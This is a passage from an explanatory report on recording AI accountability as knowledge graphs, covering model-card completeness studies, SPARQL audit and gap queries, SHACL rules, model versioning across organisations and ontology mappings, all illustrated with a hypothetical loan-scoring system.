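A program can easily catch invented quotations by searching for them in the product description. A person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the statement, because a genuine quotation can be about something else. The stated confidence is useful for deciding what to check first, but it comes from the same language model as the statement, so it may also be wrong. Until someone has checked the statement, the vendor could use the new feature of RDF 1.2 to store it without asserting it. After the check, the vendor should add the reviewer's name to the graph.

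Marking the source matters even more when software fills gaps by analogy. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) fills empty fields in a model card with information from the cards of similar models and labels these additions. They may help someone choose a model, but a limitation copied from another company's card is not evidence that Bob knew about it. If a conversion script dropped the label, the guess would appear in the graph as the vendor's own statement.

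Human review limits how much time extraction can save. At one minute per triple, checking a record the size of the energy-forecasting one would take six hours, compared with the ten it took to write by hand. The vendor could check every statement about people, purposes and approvals, and only a sample of the software versions and file names. Toma and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating review on the sections where errors cluster.

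### How complete published model cards are

Extraction can't recover what nobody wrote down, and developers' published documents leave out a good deal. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an early large study, covered 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Developers may therefore benefit from writing detailed cards.

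Later counts differ on how many models have a card. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have none, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% have one. They may have used different samples or different definitions of a card. Even on the higher count, the median card has only about 238 words, too few to answer most of Naja and colleagues' questions.

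Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable uses. About 75% had some safety content, though this figure is generous because it comes from a keyword search and includes many cards with only general warnings that the model may produce harmful output. Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other AI systems helped shape a model, for instance by generating its training data.

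Smaller samples show a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 cards described the model's architecture and how its developers measured performance. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely discussed them in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards included information on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

The largest recent count is by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, similar to a list of ingredients. The researchers generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using an existing tool that also scores completeness out of 100. For each category *i*, the tool calculates

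*S*ᵢ = (fields present / total fields) × *W*ᵢ,

where *W*ᵢ is the category's weight. It adds up the categories and deducts a penalty when important fields are missing. The average score was 54, which flatters the records. Every one of them earned the full 20 points for required fields such as a serial number and a format version, which the tool can fill in without any help from the developer. In the category for model-card documentation, the average was under 20%.

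The individual fields are more informative than the score. About 73% of the records had a licence and 39% named a dataset. Almost all had some text in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description. The tool may have caused some of these gaps by overlooking information on the card. Even so, the findings of Erfan and colleagues are a good reason not to judge a graph by how many of its fields are filled.

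Toma and colleagues' 48 cards are close to a best case, because they selected popular models whose cards had at least 1,000 words. These are the numbers of cards with nothing in a given section, both for the developers' own cards and for the ones the language model wrote from the repositories:

| Section | Blank in developers' cards | Blank in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0 | 0 |
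| Person or organisation that developed the model | 1 | 6 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Intended users | 14 | 13 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Contact | 27 | 21 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |

The training datasets are missing much more often from the generated cards, probably because some developers had named them only on the card. If those developers had not written a card, the language model could not have supplied the names. The decision threshold (for LoanScorer, the score at which it recommends refusing a loan) is missing from nearly all the developers' cards. More than half also give no contact, so a reader may not know whom to ask about a gap.

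If the vendor built LoanScorer on a public model, it could probably extract the licence and the general purpose from that model's card. To find out who approved the model and what they knew about its faults, the vendor would have to ask the developers, who may not answer. The vendor's record of its own work should not have these gaps, because Alice and Bob are still there to fill in the form.

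## Querying the record and checking it for gaps

Suppose the ombudsman wants to know who approved LoanScorer and which dataset Bob trained it on. The first loan example contained neither fact, but the vendor has since added these triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | is a | Approval |
| Approving | used | LoanScorer |
| Approving | wasAssociatedWith | Carol |
| Building | used | PastLoans |
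| PastLoans | is a | Dataset |

Carol is the vendor's head of credit risk, and PastLoans is a dataset of earlier loans. The graph still contains the older triples, which connect LoanScorer to Building and Building to Alice's design.

### A query, line by line

In SPARQL, the ombudsman's question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?approver ?dataset
WHERE {
  ?approval a ex:Approval .
  ?approval prov:used ex:LoanScorer .
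  ?approval prov:wasAssociatedWith ?approver .
  ex:LoanScorer prov:wasGeneratedBy ?building .
  ?building prov:used ?dataset .
  ?dataset a ex:Dataset .
}
```

Each word that starts with a question mark is a blank for the software to fill in. The prefix *prov:* marks terms from PROV-O and *ex:* marks the vendor's own. A full query would begin with two more lines that define these prefixes.

| Line | Effect |
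|---|---|
| SELECT | Chooses which blanks to show in the result |
| ?approval a ex:Approval | Finds everything of the type Approval ("a" is short for "is a") |
| ?approval prov:used ex:LoanScorer | Keeps only approvals of LoanScorer |
| ?approval prov:wasAssociatedWith ?approver | Finds who carried out the approval |
| ex:LoanScorer prov:wasGeneratedBy ?building | Finds the activity that produced the model |
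| ?building prov:used ?dataset | Finds everything that went into that activity |
| ?dataset a ex:Dataset | Keeps only datasets, which removes Alice's design |

The result has one row:

| approver | dataset |
|---|---|
| Carol | PastLoans |

Every line of the pattern has to match, so if the vendor had not recorded an approval, the result would be empty and the ombudsman would not even learn the dataset's name. Putting the three approval lines inside an OPTIONAL block makes the software return PastLoans anyway and leave the approver blank.

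The query can also return too much. If Bob had tested the model on a second dataset and logged the test under Building, the query would return the test data as training data, because *used* does not specify what the data were for. The vendor can avoid this by recording training and testing as separate activities.

### The published audit query

Naja and colleagues published a longer query, which runs behind the audit screen of the Accountability Fabric. It starts from the people involved instead of a particular model. For each accountable agent, it finds the activities they carried out, the reports that resulted, the planned actions and results these correspond to, and the part of the system each result concerns. An OPTIONAL block adds any later action that was due to use the result, so an auditor can see which decisions a faulty specification might have affected.

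The auditor picks a person on the screen, sees a table of that person's actions and results, and can click on a value for details. This suits questions such as "What did Bob do?" better than "What happened to LoanScorer?" Markovic and colleagues described a later version with several ways to view the graph, intended for lawyers, system operators and incident investigators.

These users don't need to know SPARQL, but they see only what the query behind the screen returns. The query requires a link from each activity to a planned step, so if Bob retrained LoanScorer without a step for it in the plan, that work would not appear. A missing label on a result would also remove the row. An approval that the plan required but nobody recorded would not appear either, because there would be no activity to list.

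To find such gaps, the auditor needs a query that starts from the plan:

```
SELECT ?step
WHERE {
  ?step ep-plan:hasOutputVariable ?result .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?activity ep-plan:correspondsToStep ?step .
  }
}
```

This returns every planned step that should have produced a result but has no matching activity in the graph.

### What a missing triple means

RDF data usually come with an open-world assumption, which means that a graph may omit true facts. A missing triple therefore leaves the fact unknown rather than false. Travellers read a train timetable with a closed-world assumption, so if it doesn't list a train at 09:15, they conclude that there isn't one.

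If the gap query returns the approval step, the ombudsman can conclude only that this graph contains no approval linked to that step. Perhaps nobody approved LoanScorer, but Carol may have approved it by email, or the vendor may have entered her approval and linked it to the wrong step.

The open-world assumption can also let a suspicious entry pass without an error. Suppose the ontology states that whatever approves a model is a person, and the vendor enters "ReleaseScript" as the approver without recording what ReleaseScript is. A program that reasons in OWL, the standard language for writing ontologies, will infer that ReleaseScript is a person instead of reporting an error. To find a contradiction, it would also need a triple stating that ReleaseScript is software and a rule that no software is a person.

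Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, call a case like the untyped script a mismatch, because it breaks the rule only on the closed-world reading. They reserve "contradiction" for clashes that occur on both readings. An auditor should treat a mismatch as a reason to ask the vendor a question and a contradiction as proof that something in the record or the ontology is wrong.

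The vendor can make gaps easier to interpret by recording negative facts. If LoanScorer was released without approval, the vendor can record the decision to release it anyway, with a name and a date. The vendor can also state which parts of the record it believes are complete. A missing approval in one of those parts is then evidence against the vendor.

### A rule that reports a missing limitation

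SHACL software checks the graph as it stands, so in practice it takes the closed-world view. This rule requires every model to have a limitation:

```
ex:LimitationRule a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Model ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:limitation ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:message "This model has no recorded limitation"
  ] .
```

The *targetClass* line applies the rule to everything of the type Model. The *path* line picks the relation to check, and *minCount* sets the smallest acceptable number of values. If LoanScorer has no limitation, the software produces a report with these entries:

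| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Focus node | LoanScorer |
| Path | limitation |
| Severity | Violation |
| Message | This model has no recorded limitation |

Naja and colleagues attach a similar rule to a step in the accountability plan. The rule contains a SPARQL query that follows the links from the step to the activity, then to the report and then to a limitation. If the query finds no limitation, the software displays a warning that the element is missing.

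The published rule can miss a gap when developers repeat a step, because one limitation listed in any attempt satisfies it. Suppose Bob's first report on LoanScorer lists a limitation, and he then retrains the model and writes a second report that lists none. The software will not issue a warning, even though the vendor releases the retrained model. Checking each report separately would solve this.

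Entering "none" satisfies either rule, as it does in the Fabric's web forms. A compulsory field can therefore make the record less informative. A blank shows that Bob gave no answer, whereas "none" could mean that he looked for weaknesses and found nothing, or that he just wanted to clear the warning. If the vendor rejected the word "none", Bob might write "no known limitations at present" instead.

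A better rule would require every statement about limitations, including "none", to link to the test that supports it. An investigator who reads "none" could then see that Bob had tested LoanScorer on 200 applicants, all under 40.

### What software can check and what people must judge

Most matters that an auditor cares about have a part that software can check and another that it can't.

| Software can check whether | A person has to judge whether |
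|---|---|
| The model has a limitation | It is the one that matters most |
| Carol was allowed to approve the model | She understood the test results |
| The approval came before the release | She had enough time to read them |
| The builder and the approver are different people | The approver was free to refuse |
| The dataset has a stated use | The dataset suits this model |

An entry can pass every check in the left column and still be false. The rules that classify a system as high-risk belong in that column too, because they rely on the purpose stated in the record without verifying it.

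Software can also check that someone has made a judgement and show who made it. Naja and colleagues allow a plan to include questions such as whether somebody performed an activity "without any conflicts of interest". However, the person entering the record answers these questions, so Carol might certify her own independence. The vendor should give such questions to someone else and record that person's name next to the answer.

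### Scoring a graph by the questions it answers

*A Framework to Assess Knowledge Graphs Accountability* (Andersen, Cazalens and colleagues, 2023) presents a completeness measure called KGAcc. It treats published knowledge graphs as datasets, so its questions are about who made and maintains a graph, not about an AI system that the graph describes. The researchers started with LiQuID, a list of 207 questions about datasets, kept the 23 that common vocabularies could express, and split some of these to produce 30 questions.

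Each question becomes one or more ASK queries, which return only true or false. For example, one query checks whether the graph contains a triple that names the graph's publisher. A true result scores 1, and a false result or an error scores 0. A question with several queries gets the average of their scores.

KGAcc sorts the questions into groups, such as "who" questions about the use of the data. The score of a group *ℓ* is a weighted average:

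*A*(*ℓ*) = Σ *w*(*q*) × *s*(*q*) / Σ *w*(*q*),

where *s*(*q*) is the score of question *q*, *w*(*q*) is its weight, and both sums run over the questions in the group. When Andersen and colleagues split a LiQuID question into *m* parts, each part has a weight of 1/*m*. Here is the group of "who" questions about use, with invented answers:

| Question | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
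| Who publishes the graph? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Who has the right to use it? | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Who is intended to use it? | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The group scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Above this level, KGAcc takes plain averages. Data usage has five groups, so if the other four scored 0.5 each, data usage would score (0.75 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.55. The overall score is the average of the scores for data collection, maintenance and usage. If collection scored 0.5 and maintenance 0, the graph would score (0.5 + 0 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.35.

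In June 2023, Andersen and colleagues tried 336 public addresses for querying knowledge graphs, and only 26 provided any accountability information. The others were unavailable or did not have it in an easily accessible form. The 26 addresses had 166 datasets, which scored between 3.1% and 59%, with an average of 26%. The average was 41% for usage, 25% for collection and 12% for maintenance. Six of the 30 queries never succeeded, including one for the date when a dataset will stop being available. Publishers may never have thought about that date.

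These scores measure what a program can find inside the graph. Andersen and colleagues point out that some publishers may put the information on a web page instead, and they consider such graphs less transparent because the information is harder to access. This is reasonable, but a score of zero doesn't mean that nobody knows who made the data. A high score can also mislead, since a publisher listed as "unknown" would pass.

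The averaging gives some questions much more influence than others. Collection has five questions and usage has 20, but each group counts for a third of the total score. A full answer about who created the data adds 1/12 to the total, while naming the publisher adds only 1/30. Andersen and colleagues plan to try other weights.

LoanScorer's vendor could keep the method and use its own questions, such as the 127 from Naja and colleagues. Some would not apply, so a fair measure would be

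completeness = answered / (all questions − not applicable).

If the vendor answered 80 questions and marked 15 as not applicable, the result would be 80 / 112, or 71%. If Bob then marked 20 of the unanswered questions as not applicable, the result would rise to 80 / 92, or 87%, without any new information. Developers in the FactSheets study often dismissed the question about bias this way, so the vendor should publish the number of exclusions and the reason for each. A list of the unanswered questions would be more useful to the ombudsman than either percentage.

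### Audits that run continuously

Waltersdorfer and Sabou (2025) argue in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for AI System Auditing and Transparency* that current AI auditing tools lack semantic context, a shared description of what the data they collect refer to. Auditors therefore have trouble collecting, combining, querying and analysing the data. Waltersdorfer and Sabou think knowledge graphs could help by giving records from different sources a common structure. Their position paper does not test whether auditors who use knowledge graphs find more problems.

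Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, had already proposed a way to organise such audits. Most audits of AI systems are manual and happen once, and they wanted software to repeat the checks regularly, as it does in continuous financial auditing. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering concrete questions about a system. An audit has four steps:

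1. choose the goal and the questions;
2. decide what evidence to collect and how to combine it;
3. collect the evidence while the system runs, preferably automatically;
4. analyse it and report the results, after which another audit can begin.

The proposal draws on two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key information from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded and how the system's confidence varied over time. In the other, small health companies stored patient data on a shared platform. An auditor might check whether the software had evaluated patients' consent before collecting their data. The two projects used several programming languages and file formats, which is a good reason to combine the evidence in a graph.

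The bank could apply this approach to LoanScorer by running a nightly query that lists refusals with no recorded review by a loan officer. It might then discover within a day that officers had stopped reviewing refusals, whereas an annual audit could miss this for months. But the query would not show that an officer was approving every refusal after two seconds unless someone had included the review times.

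Most of the example questions from the two projects can be answered from logs, since they are about runs, confidence values, consent checks and software libraries. None is about who made a decision, although AuditMAI's general examples include one about who created a model. Continuous auditing will probably work best for the technical part of an accountability record. Waltersdorfer and colleagues built a prototype, AuditBox, that implements part of the proposal, but had not yet evaluated the proposal as a whole. They acknowledge that selection and observer bias may have affected what they learned from the projects.

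The agency's auditors had limited technical knowledge, so they needed ready-made queries. These work for questions that somebody foresaw, but an ombudsman with an unexpected question needs another way to get an answer.

### Asking in plain language

A language model can write the SPARQL query. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026) describes a system whose prompt contains general instructions for writing queries, the whole ontology, a few conventions for the subject area and the user's question. The model replies with a query, and software removes any commentary, runs the query on the graph and returns the rows.

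The wording of the ontology makes a big difference to how well a language model can query a graph. In the graph of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, the relation *publishedIn* gives the name of a journal or conference as text, and *publishedInStream* gives its identifier. Fitch gave the model clearer names, *venueName* and *venue*, and had software translate them back before running the query. On 1,000 questions, the share of exactly correct results rose from 56% to 81%. Plainer names for terms such as *InformationRealization* might similarly help a language model query the accountability ontologies.

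Recent error rates vary a lot. Orzechowski and colleagues tested models on a graph about proteins, using them as agents that can try several queries before answering. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* on a competition between eight systems, which their own system won.

| Test | Questions | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 210 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% correct |
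| Proteins (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 210 | Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% correct |
| DBLP (Fitch) | 1,000 | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3% exactly correct |
| A company's undocumented graph, in English (Smeros and colleagues) | 50 | SPARQL-LLM | F1 of 85% |
| The same company's graph (Smeros and colleagues) | 50 | Runner-up | F1 of 64% |

An ombudsman would probably get less accurate results than the best figures suggest. Software generated the protein questions from templates, and Sonnet was far less accurate on questions that people had written. Fitch had a language model rewrite the DBLP questions to make them clearer. On an earlier version of the test, 57.6% of the system's results contained all the expected rows, compared with 89.9% on the revised one. Fitch also repaired the reference answers and did not measure the effect of each change separately, so the clearer wording may explain only part of the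 difference.

Wrong answers are also hard to notice. In the protein test, only 2.5% of them came from queries that returned nothing, and almost all the others looked plausible. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a query for "Who founded Dublin?" that returns people born there. The query runs and returns people, so the mistake is easy to miss. Similarly, a query about who approved LoanScorer could return Bob, who built it.

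Checking queries against the ontology does not solve this. A check against the protein graph's own ontology flagged 19% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Most of the false alarms sampled involved terms that the ontology did not declare, and most of the rest came from reading the ontology under a closed-world assumption. A language model that judged the answers caught more errors, but when agents retried the answers it flagged, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had more success with *GGC*, which corrects only the queries that look risky and raised accuracy from 90% to 98% on one benchmark.

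Sometimes more than one query is a defensible way to answer a question. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gives the example of counting science fiction novelists in DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. The benchmark's query returned 2,892, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's query returned 1,116. Both are defensible because DBpedia has two relations for genre, which cover different sets of books. A user who saw only the number would not know that the model had made a choice.

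The software should therefore show the query next to the answer. An ombudsman who can't read SPARQL can give the query to someone who can, and the vendor can object if it uses the wrong relation. Anyone can also run it again on the same graph and get the same result, which is not guaranteed if they ask the language model again. For routine matters such as approvals, it would be safer to use a query that an expert has already checked and keep the language model for questions nobody foresaw.

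If the query finds no approval, the reply to the ombudsman should be that this record contains no approval matching the query. A language model could easily generate the incorrect reply that nobody approved LoanScorer.

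## Linking records from different organisations

The ombudsman has so far needed only the vendor's and the bank's records, but other organisations may have made parts of LoanScorer. Suppose it uses TextReader, another firm's language model, to find applicants' incomes in their bank statements. The supplier runs TextReader on its own servers and trained it on data from many sources, including text written by other companies' models. If the bank refuses an applicant because TextReader misread a statement, the ombudsman can learn from the vendor's record who chose TextReader, but not who built it or what its builders knew about its faults. The ombudsman needs the supplier's record for that, and perhaps the records of the supplier's own suppliers.

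### How long the chains are

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces such chains for Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3, four language models with unusually detailed public documentation. Its system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to read a model's papers, model cards and code and list the models and datasets that contributed to it. The agent then does the same for each item on the list. The graph has 2,526 models and datasets, 9,112 dependencies and chains of up to eight links. For each of the four models, at least three quarters of the verified dependencies lead to another organisation's work.

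Many of these dependencies are hard to discover from the finished model or its card. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages, among the model's training data. A classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected these pages, but SmolLM3's card does not name Llama. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's output to improve most other language models. Whether that covers these ratings is an open legal question, and someone who read only SmolLM3's card would not know that it arises.

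ModSleuth found more than three times as many verified dependencies as the best general-purpose system given the same task. However, a language model did most of the verifying. The graph also covers only what companies have published, so Adhikesaven and colleagues call it a lower bound. They first tried to trace dependencies by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still did not have a reasonably complete list.

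### What has to match

ModSleuth had more trouble working out whether two documents referred to the same model than it had reading them. Two organisations can join their graphs properly only if they agree on identifiers, versions and vocabulary.

| What differs | Example | Effect on a query |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The bank writes "CreditTool" and the vendor writes "LoanScorer" | It stops at the bank's record |
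| Version | The vendor and the bank both write "TextReader" but mean different versions | It returns a wrong answer |
| Vocabulary | The bank records an "AI user" and the vendor a "deployer" | It misses one of them |

If the bank has already used the wrong identifier, it can add a triple using OWL's *sameAs* relation to state that CreditTool and LoanScorer are the same thing. Everything true of one then becomes true of the other. If CreditTool is the bank's own installation, with a stricter threshold for refusing loans, *sameAs* would attribute the bank's threshold to the vendor's product. In that case, it would be better to record CreditTool as an installation of LoanScorer.

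Organisations need identifiers too. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents. The raw results had 15,406 names, and merging the variants left about 9,700 actors. Cen and colleagues point out that complete merging is impossible because there is no standard definition of an organisation. For example, some users want to treat Google DeepMind as part of Google or its parent company, Alphabet, while others need to distinguish it from Google Cloud. The published data therefore keep the names from the source documents, and users can merge them as they like.

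An accountability record should keep Google DeepMind and Alphabet as separate entities and link them with a triple. A query about legal liability can then follow the link to Alphabet, while a query about who built the model can stop at Google DeepMind.

### A model that changes under the same name

A missing match at least leaves a visible gap in the answer, but a false match can look like a complete answer. Suppose the vendor tests TextReader in March, the supplier updates it in May without changing its name, and the bank refuses the applicant in June. The three organisations record the following:

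| Subject | Relation | Object | Named graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarchTest | used | TextReader | VendorRecord |
| MarchTest | result | "Read 99% of incomes correctly" | VendorRecord |
| TextReader | limitation | "Adds up the incomes of joint account holders" | SupplierRecord |
| JuneRefusal | used | TextReader | BankRecord |

The ombudsman asks whether anyone had tested the model that read this applicant's statement. The query goes from JuneRefusal to TextReader, finds MarchTest and returns a score of 99%, but nobody at the vendor had tested the updated model. The joined graph could also be unfair to the vendor. If the May update introduced the limitation, the graph makes it look as though the limitation was already there when the vendor tested the model.

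The solution is to give each version its own identifier:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| TextReader-March | specializationOf | TextReader |
| TextReader-May | specializationOf | TextReader |
| TextReader-May | wasRevisionOf | TextReader-March |
| MarchTest | used | TextReader-March |
| JuneRefusal | used | TextReader-May |

Both new relations come from PROV-O. The same query now returns no test of TextReader-May, and the supplier can attach the limitation to the version that has it. The ombudsman can still find both versions through the general entry for TextReader.

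This works only if the vendor and the bank know which version they are using. If they download a model, they can calculate its hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so matching hashes show that two organisations have the same file. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, they cannot calculate its hash, so the supplier has to tell them the version.

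If the supplier won't identify the version, the bank should at least record the date of each use. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly includes a date when it lists one model as "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)". A date does not prove which version the bank used, but the ombudsman can compare it with the supplier's list of updates if one becomes available.

Old documents are often vague about versions. A paper might mention only "Olmo 3 32B", although several models fit that description. ModSleuth handles this with an "identity lattice", which has entries at different levels of detail. The most general entry covers the whole Olmo 3 family, a more specific one covers the 32B models, and entries below that cover individual releases. ModSleuth attaches each dependency to the most specific entry that the evidence supports. If someone later finds a fault in one release, a user can see that a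 system built on "Olmo 3 32B" may have the fault, but the graph does not record that it does.

### Mapping one vocabulary to another

Records that agree on every identifier and version can still use different terms. The energy-forecasting record of Neumaier and colleagues describes a single system with two vocabularies, using AIDOC-AP's *hasRisk* for the system's risks and AIRO's *hasRiskControl* for a measure against them. A query that used AIRO's own *hasRisk* would return none of these risks unless the software also had a mapping between the two relations.

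Neumaier and colleagues used a language model to help map AIDOC-AP to other vocabularies:

1. A program compares the names and descriptions of the terms and proposes pairs with similar wording.
2. A language model reads both definitions and decides whether the terms are equivalent, closely matched or unrelated, or whether one is broader than the other. It also gives its confidence, from 0 to 1.
3. The program discards every pair with a confidence below 0.75.
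4. Experts accept, reject or refine the rest.

The language model's part is a function

*g*(*t*₁, *t*₂) = (*r*, *p*),

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two terms, *r* is the relation between them and *p* is the confidence. The process produced 21 mappings. Precision is the share for which the experts found the chosen relation appropriate.

| Vocabulary | Equivalent | Close match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
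| AIRO | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| RAInS | 2 | 4 | 66% |
| VAIR | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| ML-Onto | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| ML Schema | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| MEX-Core | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The human review seems to have been necessary. About two of the six RAInS mappings were wrong (66% precision), but the language model's confidence was at least 0.85 for every mapping in the table, so the 0.75 threshold could not have caught these errors. RAInS is the vocabulary with the terms for people and approvals, so a wrong mapping could send an investigator to the wrong person.

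The process can also miss mappings, because the language model is given only pairs with similar wording, and two vocabularies may describe the same thing in different words. Precision does not measure how many such pairs the program missed. With only 21 mappings, the experts could have looked for missing ones by hand.

### When two terms only overlap

Declaring two types equivalent in OWL means that they have exactly the same members. If the types only overlap, software can wrongly infer that every member of one also belongs to the other.

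In AIRO, for example, the bank is LoanScorer's deployer and the loan officer is an AI user. A self-employed accountant who uses an AI system at work is both its deployer and its user. If someone declared "deployer" and "AI user" equivalent, the software would infer that the loan officer is a deployer, and a query for everyone with a deployer's legal duties would return the loan officer, who is only an employee.

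Such mistakes can also combine. In the AI Act, "operator" covers providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. Suppose one organisation declares AI users equivalent to deployers, and another declares deployers equivalent to operators. When their graphs are linked, the software infers that every provider is an AI user. LoanScorer's vendor would then count as a user of its own product, although neither organisation stated this.

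Golpayegani and colleagues point out that a risk can have good or bad effects under the ISO standard on risk vocabulary, while the AI Act's definition of risk covers only harm. A bank that follows the ISO standard might record a "risk" that LoanScorer brings in more good customers than expected. If a mapping treated the two meanings as equivalent, this entry would appear in a list of possible harms.

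AIDOC-AP may cause a subtler problem. Neumaier and colleagues declare some of its relations equivalent to existing ones but restrict what their own versions can connect. In OWL, a restriction on one relation also applies to any equivalent relation. Suppose AIDOC-AP had a relation *hasSource* that could start only from an AI dataset, and declared it equivalent to a library catalogue's relation for sources. Once the two graphs were joined, software would infer that every book with a source is an AI dataset. Declaring the restricted relation a special case of the general one would be safer, because inferences would then go only from the special case to the general.

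When nobody is sure how two terms relate, a close match is the better choice. People and search tools can use it to find related entries, but OWL software does not infer from it that members of one type also belong to the other.

### AIRO and VAIR inside a larger vocabulary

Organisations need fewer mappings if they use the same vocabulary from the start. Golpayegani and colleagues therefore proposed AIRO and VAIR, their vocabularies for describing AI uses and risks, to the W3C community group behind the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). The group began in 2019 and had mainly developed terms for recording how organisations process personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AIRO already used some of these terms, such as those for sensitive data and for the people the data describe.

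The group discussed whether AI fell within its scope, agreed to expand the scope, and divided DPV into modules. It then created an extension for AI and another for the AI Act, and added concepts from AIRO and VAIR to its existing extensions for technology and risk. The members had to accept each concept and its place in the larger vocabulary, so people outside the original team also reviewed the work.

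This should suit the bank, because LoanScorer processes personal data as well as using AI. With one vocabulary, the bank can describe the applicants once and use the description for both laws. But AIRO and VAIR are still available separately, and Golpayegani and colleagues recommend them to people who want something simpler. So a bank that uses DPV and a vendor that uses AIRO would still need a mapping, even though their terms have the same origin.

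To measure uptake, the researchers analysed studies that had cited their original papers on the two vocabularies by July 2026. A study could fall into more than one category.

| | Citing AIRO | Citing VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Studies analysed | 63 | 58 |
| Discussed it as related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reused the ontology | 22 | 8 |
| Reused the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |

The reported total of 121 studies counts ten twice, so there were 111. The reuse figures also overstate how much reuse helps to join records, because they include studies that treated the ontologies as a catalogue of ideas for people to read, and copying an idea without its identifier does not make two graphs compatible. Still, there was some interest from industry. IBM's researchers reused AIRO in a tool for managing AI risks, and Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five questions about a system's use.

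Only two studies reused AIRO through DPV. The integration may make records easier to join, but so far very little evidence shows that it has. A survey of citations would miss any company that uses DPV without publishing a paper about it.

Anyone choosing a vocabulary should verify its competitors' descriptions of it. Neumaier and colleagues' comparison of ontologies gives AIRO a cross for regulatory grounding, defined as explicit grounding in legal or regulatory texts. Golpayegani and colleagues name the AI Act as their primary source, and AIRO takes the definitions of five concepts, including provider and deployer, from Article 3 of the Act. By Neumaier and colleagues' definition, AIRO should have a tick. They may have meant that AIRO does not tie each term to Annex IV, as AIDOC-AP does, but they give VAIR a tick while noting that it is not directly grounded in that annex either. AIRO links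 its concepts to the sources of their definitions, so a vendor can check the grounding for itself.

### Public maps of who depends on whom

Outsiders can also assemble a map from public information without waiting for companies to link their records. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), from Stanford University, was an early attempt. It started with 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, linked by 356 dependencies. One chain went from LAION-5B, a dataset of images from the web, to the image generator Stable Diffusion and then to an image-editing product. Stanford CRFM's public introduction to the map, also titled *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), listed questions it could help answer, such as which products would be affected if OpenAI's service went down.

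By 2024 the map had grown to 112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications from 117 organisations. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) compares the map's purpose to that of car recalls. When cars from different manufacturers develop the same fault, American regulators can trace it to a shared part and have the affected cars recalled. The researchers doubted that anyone could rely on a similar process if a widely used AI dataset proved faulty. Britain's competition authority used the map to monitor the market, for example by counting open and closed models.

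The map would be less useful to the ombudsman. It gives each family of models one entry, so all sizes of Llama 3 share an entry. Bommasani and colleagues chose this to keep the map simple, but it hides the version differences that mattered in the TextReader example. They also describe gaps they call "dark matter", such as the undisclosed data behind GPT-4. Many companies advertise that a product uses OpenAI's models without stating which one.

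The team updated the map weekly in 2024 and was still adding models in early 2025. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) used a March 2025 snapshot with 418 models, some released as late as February.

Two of its creators have since worked on the map by Cen and colleagues, which covers organisations instead of individual models and is regularly updated by software. The map records investments, partnerships and regulation as well as the supply of models and data. For example, one entry records that ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. In a manual check of 50 entries, the researchers found that 45 were right on all five points they examined and one had the wrong status. They could not check the sources for the other four. The map could help the ombudsman decide which companies to ask for records, but it does not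 show which version of a model a product used or who approved it.

### Bills of materials and Croissant

The formats most likely to connect companies' records may come from software security and data publishing. Software companies list a program's components in a bill of materials. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists for the products that use that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

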